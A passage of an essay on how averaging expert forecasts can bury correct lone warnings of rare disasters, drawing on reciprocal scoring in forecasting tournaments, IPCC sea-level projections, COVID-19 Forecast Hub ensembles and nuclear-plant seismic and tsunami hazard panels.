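People would be rewarded just as well for agreeing on a lazy answer, though the hope is that those who expect skilled strangers to look for the truth will look for it too. In an example from Karger and colleagues' paper, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They can all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The paper rules out the lazy answers by assuming that at least one person is known to work hard, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

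That last assumption fails for a dissenter. Suppose the tenth panel member is right that the risk is 20%, and knows that the other team's median will be 0.1%. Under reciprocal scoring, an honest forecast has a squared distance of 0.0396 from that median, and copying the median reduces it to zero. Under the Brier score, switching from 20% to 0.1% would worsen the dissenter's expected score by the same 0.0396. Reciprocal scoring also gives the dissenter no compensation if the disaster later happens.

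People may care about the truth as well as the prize, and the paper's mathematical model allows for this. If α is the weight a forecaster puts on accuracy and π the weight on the prize, the best forecast is

(α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π).

If accuracy and the prize matter equally, the dissenter reports about 10%. If the prize matters twice as much as accuracy, the dissenter reports 6.7%, and the mean of the panel of ten falls to 0.76%. In the model, accuracy and the prize don't conflict, because each forecaster's own evidence is also their best guide to what the others will say.

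Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem of private information. A forecaster who has read an obscure, untranslated article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. They propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 opponents independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But the prize depends on the other team's median, so an opponent who finds the article must also persuade about half the team. Large teams help even less when the dissent rests on a different judgment of evidence everyone has seen.

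### Tests of reciprocal scoring

The main defence of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards care in forecasts that have no outcome to score, such as those about 2100. In one short-range test, it did nearly as well as scoring against reality. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. Karger and colleagues told each person, at random, that their forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, scored against superforecasters' answers, or not scored. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

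| Group | Median error, best guesses | Median error, five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are in standard deviations relative to the average of the unscored group, and lower is better. The two kinds of scoring were indistinguishable on best guesses, but reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the five percentiles, which ran from the 5th to the 95th.

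Neither measure tests judgment about tails. The percentile measure adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, so it favours people who put all five percentiles close together. The participants also had little reason to think that superforecasters would be wrong about the weather in a predictable direction. The experiment shows that the method encourages effort on ordinary questions, but it did not test a case where a dissenter would be punished.

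A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted American Covid deaths under various policies. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Together they forecast far too few deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the total was almost 379,000. For 2021, their median was about 110,000 and their 95th percentile was 300,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. The study shows that two separate teams can agree closely and both be wrong, but it had no comparison group using a different scoring method, so these errors may have had nothing to do with reciprocal scoring.

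Of the 19 participants who completed a follow-up survey, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by a modest 15% on average. All seven had used their own team's median to estimate the other team's, even if that estimate might be inaccurate. Four had suspected the other team of bias, and three had thought they had information it lacked. These are the causes of misreporting that theory predicts.

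*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a later proposal for forecasting tournaments, recommends treating such scores warily, as imperfect proxies for accuracy. It also suggests asking two questions side by side, one about the event and one about the other team's median. A dissenter can then answer 20% to the first and 0.1% to the second, which preserves the warning, provided the organiser pools the answers to the first.

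### Predicting other people in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT participants who were best at predicting one another's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This pattern could arise even if the lower estimates are not more reliable.

Suppose everyone on the panel of ten assumes that other people think as they do. The nine who say 0.1% correctly predict a median of 0.1%, while the dissenter predicts 20% and is badly wrong. The majority can therefore score perfectly on this question without knowing anything about the disaster. Something similar may have happened in the tournament, where Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. That error is a reason to doubt their knowledge of their colleagues' views, and perhaps their judgment in general, but the short-range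 results discussed earlier gave no reason to discount high estimates.

The tournament is also evidence against strong herding, since four months of debate with prizes for persuasion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They think it more likely that participants looked for support for what they already believed, because nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The high estimates therefore survived the discussion, along with any mistakes in them.

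Participants offered more practical explanations in the comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details. Another thought comment threads were too limited for such complex questions and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether team identities had made people stubborn.

Dropout also removed views from the final pool. One reader noted dropout rates of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The same reader suspected that the experts willing to join and stay were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which would have raised the estimates rather than lowered them.

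### The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range

Some assessment panels have to agree on a text instead of submitting separate forecasts, and a concern that nobody can quantify may be left out of their figures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, faced this problem with sea level. IPCC (2007) projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999, across six greenhouse gas emissions scenarios.

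The IPCC calculated the range by assuming that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica at about the recent rate, although scientists had already seen some glaciers speed up. In an illustrative calculation, it let the ice flow increase with temperature. This added as much as 17 centimetres in the highest scenario, which would have raised the upper figure from 59 centimetres to 76. Someone who designed a sea wall for the published maximum of 59 centimetres would have missed this higher possibility, even though it appeared in the same table.

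In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the drive for agreement draws attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, yet the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was narrower than its 2001 range and had a lower upper end. They compared this with research on the ozone layer, where most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions and left them out of their models. After the ozone hole was discovered in 1985, researchers found that those reactions were the missing cause.

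The IPCC's authors had substantial reasons. Records of sea level were short, the methods for projecting land ice had poorly known errors, and no model linked warming to faster ice flow. They said they could not assess how likely the alternatives were or give a best estimate. They attributed the narrower range to a different treatment of uncertainty and calculated that the 2001 report would have given similar ranges under the same treatment. In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), they called the criticism misleading. The summary for policymakers had stated that larger values "cannot be excluded".

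Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that readers remember numbers and ignore qualifications, and that people often quoted the 59 centimetres without its caveats. A chart by the environmental centre GRID-Arendal, *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, shows how easily qualifications can be lost. The accompanying text quotes the IPCC's caveat in full, but also labels the range "90% confidence limits". The IPCC had described the range only as the spread of model results, and had declined to say how likely the true figure was to fall inside it.

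It is less clear whether social pressure played a part. The climate scientist James Hansen argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that caution was stopping scientists from communicating the danger. But when O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved in the report for *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), none mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The researchers attribute the missing projection mainly to new observations that undermined the old models, and partly to changes in the writing teams and the organisation of chapters.

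The authors left the number out because they lacked a method they trusted, not because they had voted down a dissenter's forecast, and they published the rest of the range without it. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that they could instead have published the range of possible figures for the ice sheet and stated that they did not agree. The same report showed the full spread of estimates where experts disagreed about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Later IPCC reports describe unlikely but severe outcomes separately from the main range.

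## How often lone warnings of rare events are right

Recovering a warning that aggregation has hidden is worthwhile only if such warnings come true often enough to justify acting on them. The strongest evidence against deferring to dissenters is that people who correctly predict extreme events tend to be poor forecasters overall.

### Extreme predictions that came true

The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang made this case in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a Wall Street Journal survey of economic forecasters.

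Their explanation is that extreme outcomes are rare, so a careful forecaster who sees signs of a boom predicts only a modest rise, while one who overreacts takes the signs at face value. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises it, people who consider all the available information seldom make extreme predictions, so a correct one is more likely to come from someone who overreacts.

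A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters see the same clue, which is the true value plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The careful forecaster reports half the clue, which is the best forecast, while the overreacting forecaster reports the whole clue. Values above 2 count as extreme and occur in about 23 of every 1,000 cases.

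| Per 1,000 cases | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values predicted | 2.3 | 79 |
| Predictions that come true | 1.4 | 14 |
| Share that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster makes ten times as many correct extreme predictions as the careful forecaster, despite having twice the average squared error. Of all its extreme predictions, 18% come true, eight times the base rate. Anyone who knew about the overreaction could halve the forecasts and do as well as the careful forecaster.

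*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes survey data in which one analyst correctly predicted six extreme outcomes for interest rates and inflation, more than anyone else, but had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods. In the laboratory, too, people whose wild bets paid off were the worst predictors on average.

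Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. They found a correlation of 0.53 between forecasters' success at predicting such outcomes and their average error. The investing blog Daily Speculations criticised the study for using only three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and argued that the correlation was partly built into the measure. Anyone who often makes extreme forecasts will tend to correctly predict more extreme outcomes and also make more large errors. This is a fair objection to treating the correlation as a measure of talent, but the same effect is the reason to distrust a reputation based on a few spectacular hits. Denrell thinks that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill.

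### From inflation forecasts to disasters

These results carry over only partly to tail risks, because the economists in the survey gave a single figure for each quantity. An economist who saw a 20% chance of very high inflation would normally still have forecast a moderate rate, so an extreme forecast meant that the forecaster expected an extreme outcome. The dissenter on the panel of ten makes a much weaker claim, since a forecast of 20% means that the disaster probably won't happen. If the dissenter is calibrated, no disaster will follow four out of five such warnings.

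The extreme outcomes were also fairly common, since one analyst predicted six of them in three years. The study ranked people by average error, which counts a false prediction of high inflation as heavily as a failure to predict it. But when a disaster would cost a hundred times as much as protection against it, failing to predict it is far worse than a false alarm.

Overreaction can still distort probabilities. Suppose the base rate of a disaster is 0.1% and the dissenter forecasts 20%, having moved twice as far from the base rate, in log-odds, as the evidence justifies. The right forecast is then 1.6%. A decision-maker should discount the warning heavily but still act on it, because 1.6% is above the panel's 1% threshold.

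### When mostly false alarms are worth acting on

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common the disaster is, how often dissenters warn of real disasters, and how often they warn of disasters that never happen. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases end in disaster, and dissenters raise the alarm before half of the disasters and in 5% of the other cases. They raise 50 alarms before the 100 disasters and 495 in the other 9,900 cases, so 50 of the 545 alarms, or 9.2%, are right.

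In general, if p is the base rate, h the share of disasters with an alarm and f the share of uneventful cases with one, the chance that an alarm is right is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

Only 9.2% of these alarms are correct, but that is far above the panel's 1% threshold for acting. At the panel's cost of 1 per alarm, acting on all 545 alarms costs 545 and prevents losses of 5,000. If protection cost 10 per alarm, the threshold would be 10%, and acting on the same alarms would cost 5,450 to prevent the same losses.

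According to Scientific American, the economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that Wall Street indexes had predicted "nine out of the last five recessions". If those nine alarms included all five recessions, 56% of the alarms were right, which would be an excellent rate for disaster warnings.

Much rarer disasters are less favourable to dissenters. The table assumes that they still raise the alarm before half of all disasters.

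| Base rate | False alarms in 1% of uneventful cases | In 5% | In 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.99% | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.02% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the chance that a warning is right falls just short of the 1% threshold for the dissenters in the first example, and well short of it for people who raise alarms in 20% of uneventful cases.

These figures are based only on the alarm, but the silence of the other panel members can be stronger evidence. Suppose each of the ten members independently has a 50% chance of raising the alarm before a disaster and a 5% chance otherwise. One alarm multiplies the odds of disaster by 10, while each silent member multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Four silent members are enough to outweigh the alarm. With nine, the probability of disaster falls from the base rate of 1% to 0.03%, because about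 five of the ten members would usually raise the alarm before a disaster.

This is a stronger argument against lone dissenters than their high rate of false alarms, but it holds only if the other nine had their own chance to detect the danger. If they never looked at the relevant evidence, the estimate remains 9.2%.

### Means and medians at the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A full set of competing forecasts survives for several surges of the COVID-19 pandemic. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a University of Massachusetts laboratory, began collecting them in April 2020. That was too late to test whether anyone foresaw the pandemic itself. Judgmental forecasts from early 2020 are better evidence for that.

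Each week, research teams forecast deaths, and later also cases, one to four weeks ahead. They submitted quantiles, such as a case count they thought had a 97.5% chance of not being exceeded. The Hub combined the forecasts into an ensemble, one quantile at a time, and the CDC used the ensemble in its official forecasts.

The Hub switched from a mean to a median in July 2020. Ray, Brooks and colleagues explain in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) that teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors, bad assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's figures contained a large spike of deaths that the data providers later reassigned to earlier dates, and some models' forecasts for the state were wrong by orders of magnitude.

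The mean and median ensembles scored similarly in most weeks, but extreme forecasts from individual models occasionally made the mean fail badly. In most comparisons, the median's average and worst scores were both better, often by a large margin. European data gave similar results, and organisers there also switched from the mean to the median.

When cases were rising, the median gave lower forecasts than the mean, which was a drawback because the ensemble's case forecasts already tended to be too low. For deaths, neither method was consistently better calibrated.

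An inaccurate outlier can also improve the mean. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) examined forecasts of deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending 25 December 2021. The least accurate of nine models contributed most to the mean ensemble's accuracy because it was the only one that forecast too many deaths. But across ten models over two years, the more accurate ones generally contributed more, and five made the mean ensemble worse.

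### Surges that few models foresaw

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024) and found that the ensemble often failed when cases surged. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, case counts were within the forecasts' 95% ranges less than half the time. In the last ensemble forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, case counts in most places were outside the range at every forecast horizon. The CDC then stopped posting case forecasts.

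In July 2021, only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. A few weeks later it had the worst score because it predicted continued growth as the wave began to subside. In January 2022, a small number of models captured the rise of Omicron, but one of them, JHUAPL-Bucky, then overshot near the peak.

The Hub also tested ensembles that gave more weight to models with good recent scores. In forecasts of cases, these ensembles tended to give a successful model heavy weight just as its accuracy collapsed. Capping each model's weight at 20% or 30% greatly improved the results.

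Returning to a simple mean would have preserved little of these warnings. If 19 models forecast 10,000 cases and one correctly forecasts 30,000, the median is 10,000 and the mean is 11,000. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of their quantiles would preserve more of the warning. The lone model would then supply a twentieth of the combined probability. If the other models gave such high figures almost no chance, the upper end of the 95% range would be about 30,000. Ray and colleagues note that this method widens the range when models disagree, but would probably need a way to screen out erroneous forecasts.

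Screening out false warnings is difficult because they can look like correct ones. Several models wrongly predicted exponential growth in Florida and Texas, and their forecasts closely resembled the few successful ones from the Omicron wave. A filter strict enough to remove the false warnings might have removed the correct ones too.

Often there was little or no early warning for aggregation to bury. Ray and colleagues report that two or fewer models accurately predicted the growth in cases at the start of each new wave, so in some places there may have been none. Lopez and colleagues found that most teams forecast too few cases while infections were rising. In many of the worst periods, the ensemble and other models predicted that cases would rise but not how fast. If every model forecasts fewer than 15,000 cases and 30,000 occur, both the mean and the median will be too low, and the remedy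 is better data or better models.

Despite these failures, the ensemble was among the most reliable forecasts available. Of the models Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only one beat it across their measures, and that model stopped submitting forecasts before the Delta wave. Anyone who routinely followed a single outlying model would probably have done worse.

### Why ignored prophets are easy to find

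Histories of disasters make dissenters look much more reliable because they cover only cases where a disaster happened. In the earlier example, someone who studied only the 100 disasters would see that dissenters had warned of half of them, but would miss the 495 false alarms. Someone who studied only famous ignored warnings would find that all of them were right.

Some of those prophets would have been right by luck. If 20 people each independently have a 5% chance of predicting a given disaster for no good reason, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will predict it. A historian could therefore find an apparent prophet for about two-thirds of disasters even if nobody had any foresight.

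Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated this selection effect. One forecaster made the best use of the available evidence, and another added 2.5 standard deviations to each of those forecasts. Their average errors were 0.64 and 2.51 over all outcomes, but 1.35 and 1.16 among the highest 5% of outcomes, so the forecaster who always exaggerated looked better in the extreme cases. Forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a disaster therefore have an incentive to exaggerate.

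People may be misled by examples even when they know the examples were selected. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed participants successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still influenced their beliefs. Stories of ignored warnings could plausibly mislead readers in the same way.

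### Records of every warning

Measuring how often lone warnings are right requires records that someone begins before the outcomes are known. They should include:

- a precise event and deadline for each question, whether or not anyone is worried about it;
- every forecaster's dated probability, including the low ones, and the evidence each had seen;
- a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a lone warning and when repeated warnings count as one;
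- the outcome, and any protective action that followed the warning.

The last item matters because a correct warning can look false if it leads people to prevent the disaster. If engineers reinforce a dam after an alarm and the dam holds, the alarm may still have been correct.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, an analyst would collect every lone warning that gave an event a probability of about 20%, then count how many came true. About 50 warnings would usually be enough to distinguish a hit rate of 9% from one of 1%. But if dissenters raise alarms as often as in the example above, collecting 50 would take more than 900 independent questions.

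The Forecast Hub comes close to such a record. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022, including forecasts of growth that never came. A researcher could define a lone warning as a forecast at least twice the median forecast and count how often the outcome was that high. The answer would apply to short-term surges during a pandemic, which are far more common than most disasters that tail-risk panels consider.

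## Expert panels on earthquake and tsunami risk

Nuclear plants have to withstand earthquakes much rarer than any in local records, so their designers depend on experts who often disagree. Since the 1980s, specialists have argued over whether the mean or the median of the experts' views should determine how strong a plant must be. They can't settle the argument by comparing past accuracy, because nobody can build up a record on events expected once in 100,000 years.

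### Hazard curves and logic trees

A seismic hazard curve gives the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed each of a range of strengths. Engineers often measure shaking by its peak acceleration, as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Savy, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated these points on a curve for the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in New Jersey.

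| Peak acceleration | Annual probability of stronger shaking |
|---|---|
| 0.06g | 1 in 500 |
| 0.08g | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.13g | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.19g | 1 in 5,000 |

To calculate such a curve, analysts take each zone where earthquakes could start and multiply its yearly rate of earthquakes by the chance that one would shake the site harder than a given level. They then add the results. Experts may disagree about where earthquakes can happen, how often they happen, and how quickly shaking weakens with distance.

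A logic tree organises these disagreements. Each disputed question is a fork, each possible answer is a branch, and experts weight the branches so that the weights at each fork add up to 100%. Each route through the tree takes one answer to every question and produces a complete hazard curve, whose weight is the product of the weights along the route.

In a small example, experts give 70% weight to the view that large earthquakes happen near a site every 10,000 years and 30% to the view that they happen every 1,000 years. They give 80% weight to a model in which such an earthquake has a 1% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.2g, and 20% to a model in which the chance is 50%.

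| Interval between earthquakes | Chance of exceeding 0.2g | Weight of route | Annual frequency above 0.2g | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1% | 56% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 24% | 1 in 100,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 years | 50% | 14% | 1 in 20,000 | 18% |
| 1,000 years | 50% | 6% | 1 in 2,000 | 75% |

The weighted mean is 1 in 25,000 a year, forty times the median of 1 in a million. The route with the highest estimate has 6% of the weight but contributes three-quarters of the mean. If the rules require the plant to withstand any shaking more likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, it must be designed for more than 0.2g under the mean but not under the median.

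The ratio of mean to median is a useful sign of this kind of disagreement. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas used it as one of four measures of uncertainty when they compared 30 site studies. For the panel of ten, the ratio is about 21, so publishing it beside the median would alert readers to the dissenter.

### Two studies and one expert

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated earthquake hazards for nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Livermore carried out one, covering 69 sites, for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, sponsored the other. According to *Earthquake Probability in Engineering*, a lecture by Krinitzsky that is hostile to both studies, Livermore used 19 experts and EPRI used 50.

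The Livermore and EPRI studies treated ground motion differently. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) explains that Livermore asked individual experts to weight models and deliberately kept discussion to a minimum. EPRI's analysts chose and weighted three models themselves. At most sites the two studies' mean curves differed significantly, while their medians were much closer. Safety policy depended on which study people used, but several follow-up investigations failed to explain the gap completely.

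One cause was a member of Livermore's ground-motion panel known as Expert 5, whose model predicted unusually strong shaking. The Department of Energy (DOE), which has its own nuclear sites, examined his influence in a 1992 report, *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves*. For each plant, the report divided Livermore's estimate of how often shaking would exceed 0.20g by EPRI's.

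| Sites | Middle ratio, with Expert 5 | Middle ratio, without | Average ratio, with Expert 5 | Average ratio, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Soil sites | 1.68 | 1.24 | 3.59 | 2.30 |
| Rock sites | 1.75 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 1.29 |

At the middle site, removing one person's input eliminated nearly all of the difference between the two studies' median curves. His input therefore affected Livermore's result even though using the median limited its influence. A median depends on how many curves lie above it, not on how high they are, and he contributed a whole block of curves.

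Expert 5's effect on Livermore's mean is harder to isolate. DOE rules called for mean estimates, but the department distrusted both studies' means and replaced them with a "pseudo-mean", a more stable estimate multiplied by a correction factor. A reviewer of the draft guidelines estimated that including Expert 5 raised peak acceleration by 25% to 40%. On Princeton's curve, designing for 40% stronger shaking would nearly halve the yearly chance of shaking that exceeds the design level.

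The draft had included Expert 5, partly because doing so erred on the side of safety. DOE left him out of the final version. By then he had changed his model, and Livermore's revised mean for the Savannah River site in South Carolina was much lower. DOE found that its correction matched the revised mean better without him.

That was reasonable but limited evidence. The Savannah River figures were preliminary, and other experts had narrowed their uncertainty at the same time, so his change of mind accounted for only part of the fall. The site also has deep soil, whereas Expert 5's influence was greatest at rock sites. Nobody could compare either estimate with a long record of strong shaking.

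### The 1997 committee procedure

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993 to recommend a better method. The committee deliberated for four years before publishing the report by Budnitz and colleagues, as Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) recount in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*. It concluded that the differences between studies came mostly from how organisers had used their experts and less from the earth science.

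It recommended four levels of study. In the first three, one analyst or small team reviews the evidence and consults other scientists as needed. The fourth level is for the most complex and disputed questions and uses a formal panel:

1. Supporters of rival models present their cases, and everyone on the panel gets the same data.
2. Each panel member evaluates all the models, then gives a personal estimate and its uncertainty.
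3. Each member also estimates what the whole community of informed scientists would conclude if they had the same data and discussions.
4. A facilitator, usually a team of two or three people, combines the answers and takes responsibility for the result, while independent reviewers check the work.

The procedure aims to give experts equal weight, but only after discussion has removed misunderstandings and only if the panel fairly represents the wider community. Unlike Cooke's classical model, it doesn't test experts on questions with known answers. Experts record their personal views separately from their estimates of the community's view, so a dissenter can predict disagreement without hiding their own forecast.

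Extended discussion seems to have helped in the committee's trial workshops. Experts made different choices when they had to choose a single ground-motion model, but they gave remarkably similar weights when they divided weight among several. Much of their apparent disagreement came from having to choose only one model.

### How the procedure treats outliers

The committee (Budnitz and colleagues) defined an outlier as an expert whose view is far from everyone else's and who, in the judgment of the facilitator and other panel members, can't support it with good data or reasoning. In an earlier study, one expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of a 12-step scale and close to total destruction, could occur throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view 20% of the total weight. If the expert is the only one in a community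 of a hundred who holds it, the committee suggests a weight of 1%.

The correction is sensible if the panel happened to recruit the only person with an eccentric view, but it can also bury a warning. If 99 out of 100 informed scientists would say 0.1%, the dissenter's weight on the panel of ten falls to 1%, and the mean drops below the threshold for action, as it would on a panel of a hundred. The weight depends on how many scientists agree with the dissenter, which is a poor guide to whether the dissenter is right if most of them rely on the same data and theory.

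The requirement for evidence gives dissenters some protection. A dissenter with strong data doesn't meet the committee's definition of an outlier, and an expert facing a lower weight gets every opportunity to argue that their position is representative. But most of the people who judge the evidence disagree with the dissenter, and the final test is still how well the view represents the community.

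The procedure also treats high and low estimates differently. The committee saw no need to reduce the weight of an expert whose hazard estimate is below average, because one low estimate barely affects the mean. This avoids an unnecessary argument in any single study. But if organisers reduce the weight of only high outliers, their adjustments across many studies will all lower the mean.

Low estimates can be just as badly wrong. Krinitzsky asked practitioners how strongly a distant magnitude 7.5 earthquake would shake a site in Mississippi. Three of the 18 usable replies were between 0.03g and 0.05g, which he considered barely noticeable. Yet earthquakes in 1811 and 1812 had shaken the area at intensity VIII. These three respondents had used models for the western United States, where shaking fades much faster. If most of a panel made that mistake, an expert using the right model would look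 like the outlier.

Krinitzsky also describes a case in which averaging hid a correct minority. Seven engineers predicted how far a layer of clay in an embankment would settle. Two were almost exactly right, but the average prediction was 2.75 inches and the clay settled 0.66 inches. The engineers also predicted how much height would make the embankment fail. Their average was 15.8 feet, closer to the true value of 18.7 feet than any individual prediction. He concluded that a project should rely on one competent person who studies the evidence and uses other experts as reviewers. That would avoid averaging, but any warning would then depend on one person's judgment.

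### Mean or percentile

The committee's procedure produces a set of weighted curves, and engineers still have to decide which curve to build for. McGuire, Cornell and Toro argue in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005) that anyone who needs a single curve should always use the mean. They say this fits modern interpretations of probability and the way safety goals and cost-benefit analysis already work. Their position agrees with Toby Ord's argument for averaging probabilities.

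Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued the same year for choosing a percentile instead of the mean. At very low probabilities, a few extreme branches can dominate the mean, so it may lie near the median at one site and far above it at another. If engineers choose the 85th percentile, for example, they state openly how cautious they want to be, and a single extreme model can't control the design.

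In the logic tree above, the 85th percentile is 1 in 20,000 a year, close to the mean of 1 in 25,000. If the highest route's figure were ten times larger, the mean would rise to about 1 in 3,200, but the 85th percentile wouldn't change. This insensitivity is an advantage if the high figure is a mistake, like the intensity XII forecast, but a serious drawback if it is a correct warning.

A higher percentile would include the warning, but less reliably than the mean. The 95th percentile in the example is 1 in 2,000. If experts moved two percentage points of weight from the highest route to the lowest, the 95th percentile would drop tenfold to 1 in 20,000, while the mean would fall by a quarter.

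National Academies reviewers of the 1997 report found another problem with percentiles. An analyst who knows little about local faults can treat earthquakes as random events spread over a region, or build a detailed model with many possible positions for each fault. Both approaches express the same ignorance and give about the same mean, but their percentiles differ greatly.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault lies close enough to a plant to cause damaging shaking once every 1,000 years, and otherwise there is no danger. An analyst who includes the fault's position in the random part of the model gets a single estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year, so every percentile is the same. An analyst who puts the position on a logic tree gets a median of zero and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000. The mean is 1 in 10,000 either way, which favours using the mean, because a safety decision shouldn't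 depend on how an analyst labels the same uncertainty.

The mean still depends on which branches the tree contains, because experts who leave a plausible theory off the tree in effect give it a weight of zero. Ake, of the NRC, warns that failing to capture uncertainty in the inputs can bias the mean.

Official practice in the United States moved from the median to the mean. In 1997, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.165 based the design of new plants on shaking with a median annual probability of 1 in 100,000. The median was practical because the Livermore and EPRI studies roughly agreed on it. In 2007, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.208 used mean curves, and so did NRC staff when they later reassessed 96 operating plants in the central and eastern states.

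The two medians agreed, but that did not make them correct. The figure of 1 in 100,000 came from the chance of exceeding the design earthquake at 29 existing plants. NRC's *Issue 199* reports that preliminary results from 2004 raised that chance to between 6 and 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models. Most experts' estimates in the 1980s could therefore have been too low on the question where Expert 5 stood out, though this doesn't prove that his model was sound.

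### The tsunami warning at Fukushima

In Japan, a disputed estimate of tsunami risk preceded a disaster. In July 2002, a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, assessed the danger from tsunami earthquakes, which raise much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. One had killed about 22,000 people on the Sanriku coast in 1896. The Headquarters concluded that a similar earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, from northern Sanriku to the Boso peninsula near Tokyo. It estimated the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch, including the one off Fukushima.

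There was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, and other bodies based their plans on past events. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) assessed the Fukushima Daiichi plant with a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had also published in 2002. TEPCO calculated a tsunami height of 5.7 metres, well below the main buildings, which stood 10 metres above sea level. The method left out the possibility of such an earthquake altogether, rather than averaging the Headquarters' view with others.

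The society's tsunami subcommittee then developed a method that could include it. *Research for Developing Precise Tsunami Evaluation Methods* (2007) proposes a logic tree for tsunami hazards and applies it to the Pacific coast of north-eastern Japan. The subcommittee surveyed experts to set the weights on disputed branches, such as whether tsunami earthquakes can happen anywhere along the trench or only where they have happened before.

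Experts would have had to give the "anywhere" branch a very low weight for a mean to hide the warning. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. With a weight of 10% on that branch, the mean frequency of such an earthquake off Fukushima would be 1 in 5,000 a year. A mean below 1 in 100,000 would have required a weight under 0.5%. Even if only one in ten such earthquakes flooded the plant, the weight would have had to be under 5% to bring the mean frequency of flooding below 1 in 100,000. A median would have hidden the danger completely at any weight under 50%.

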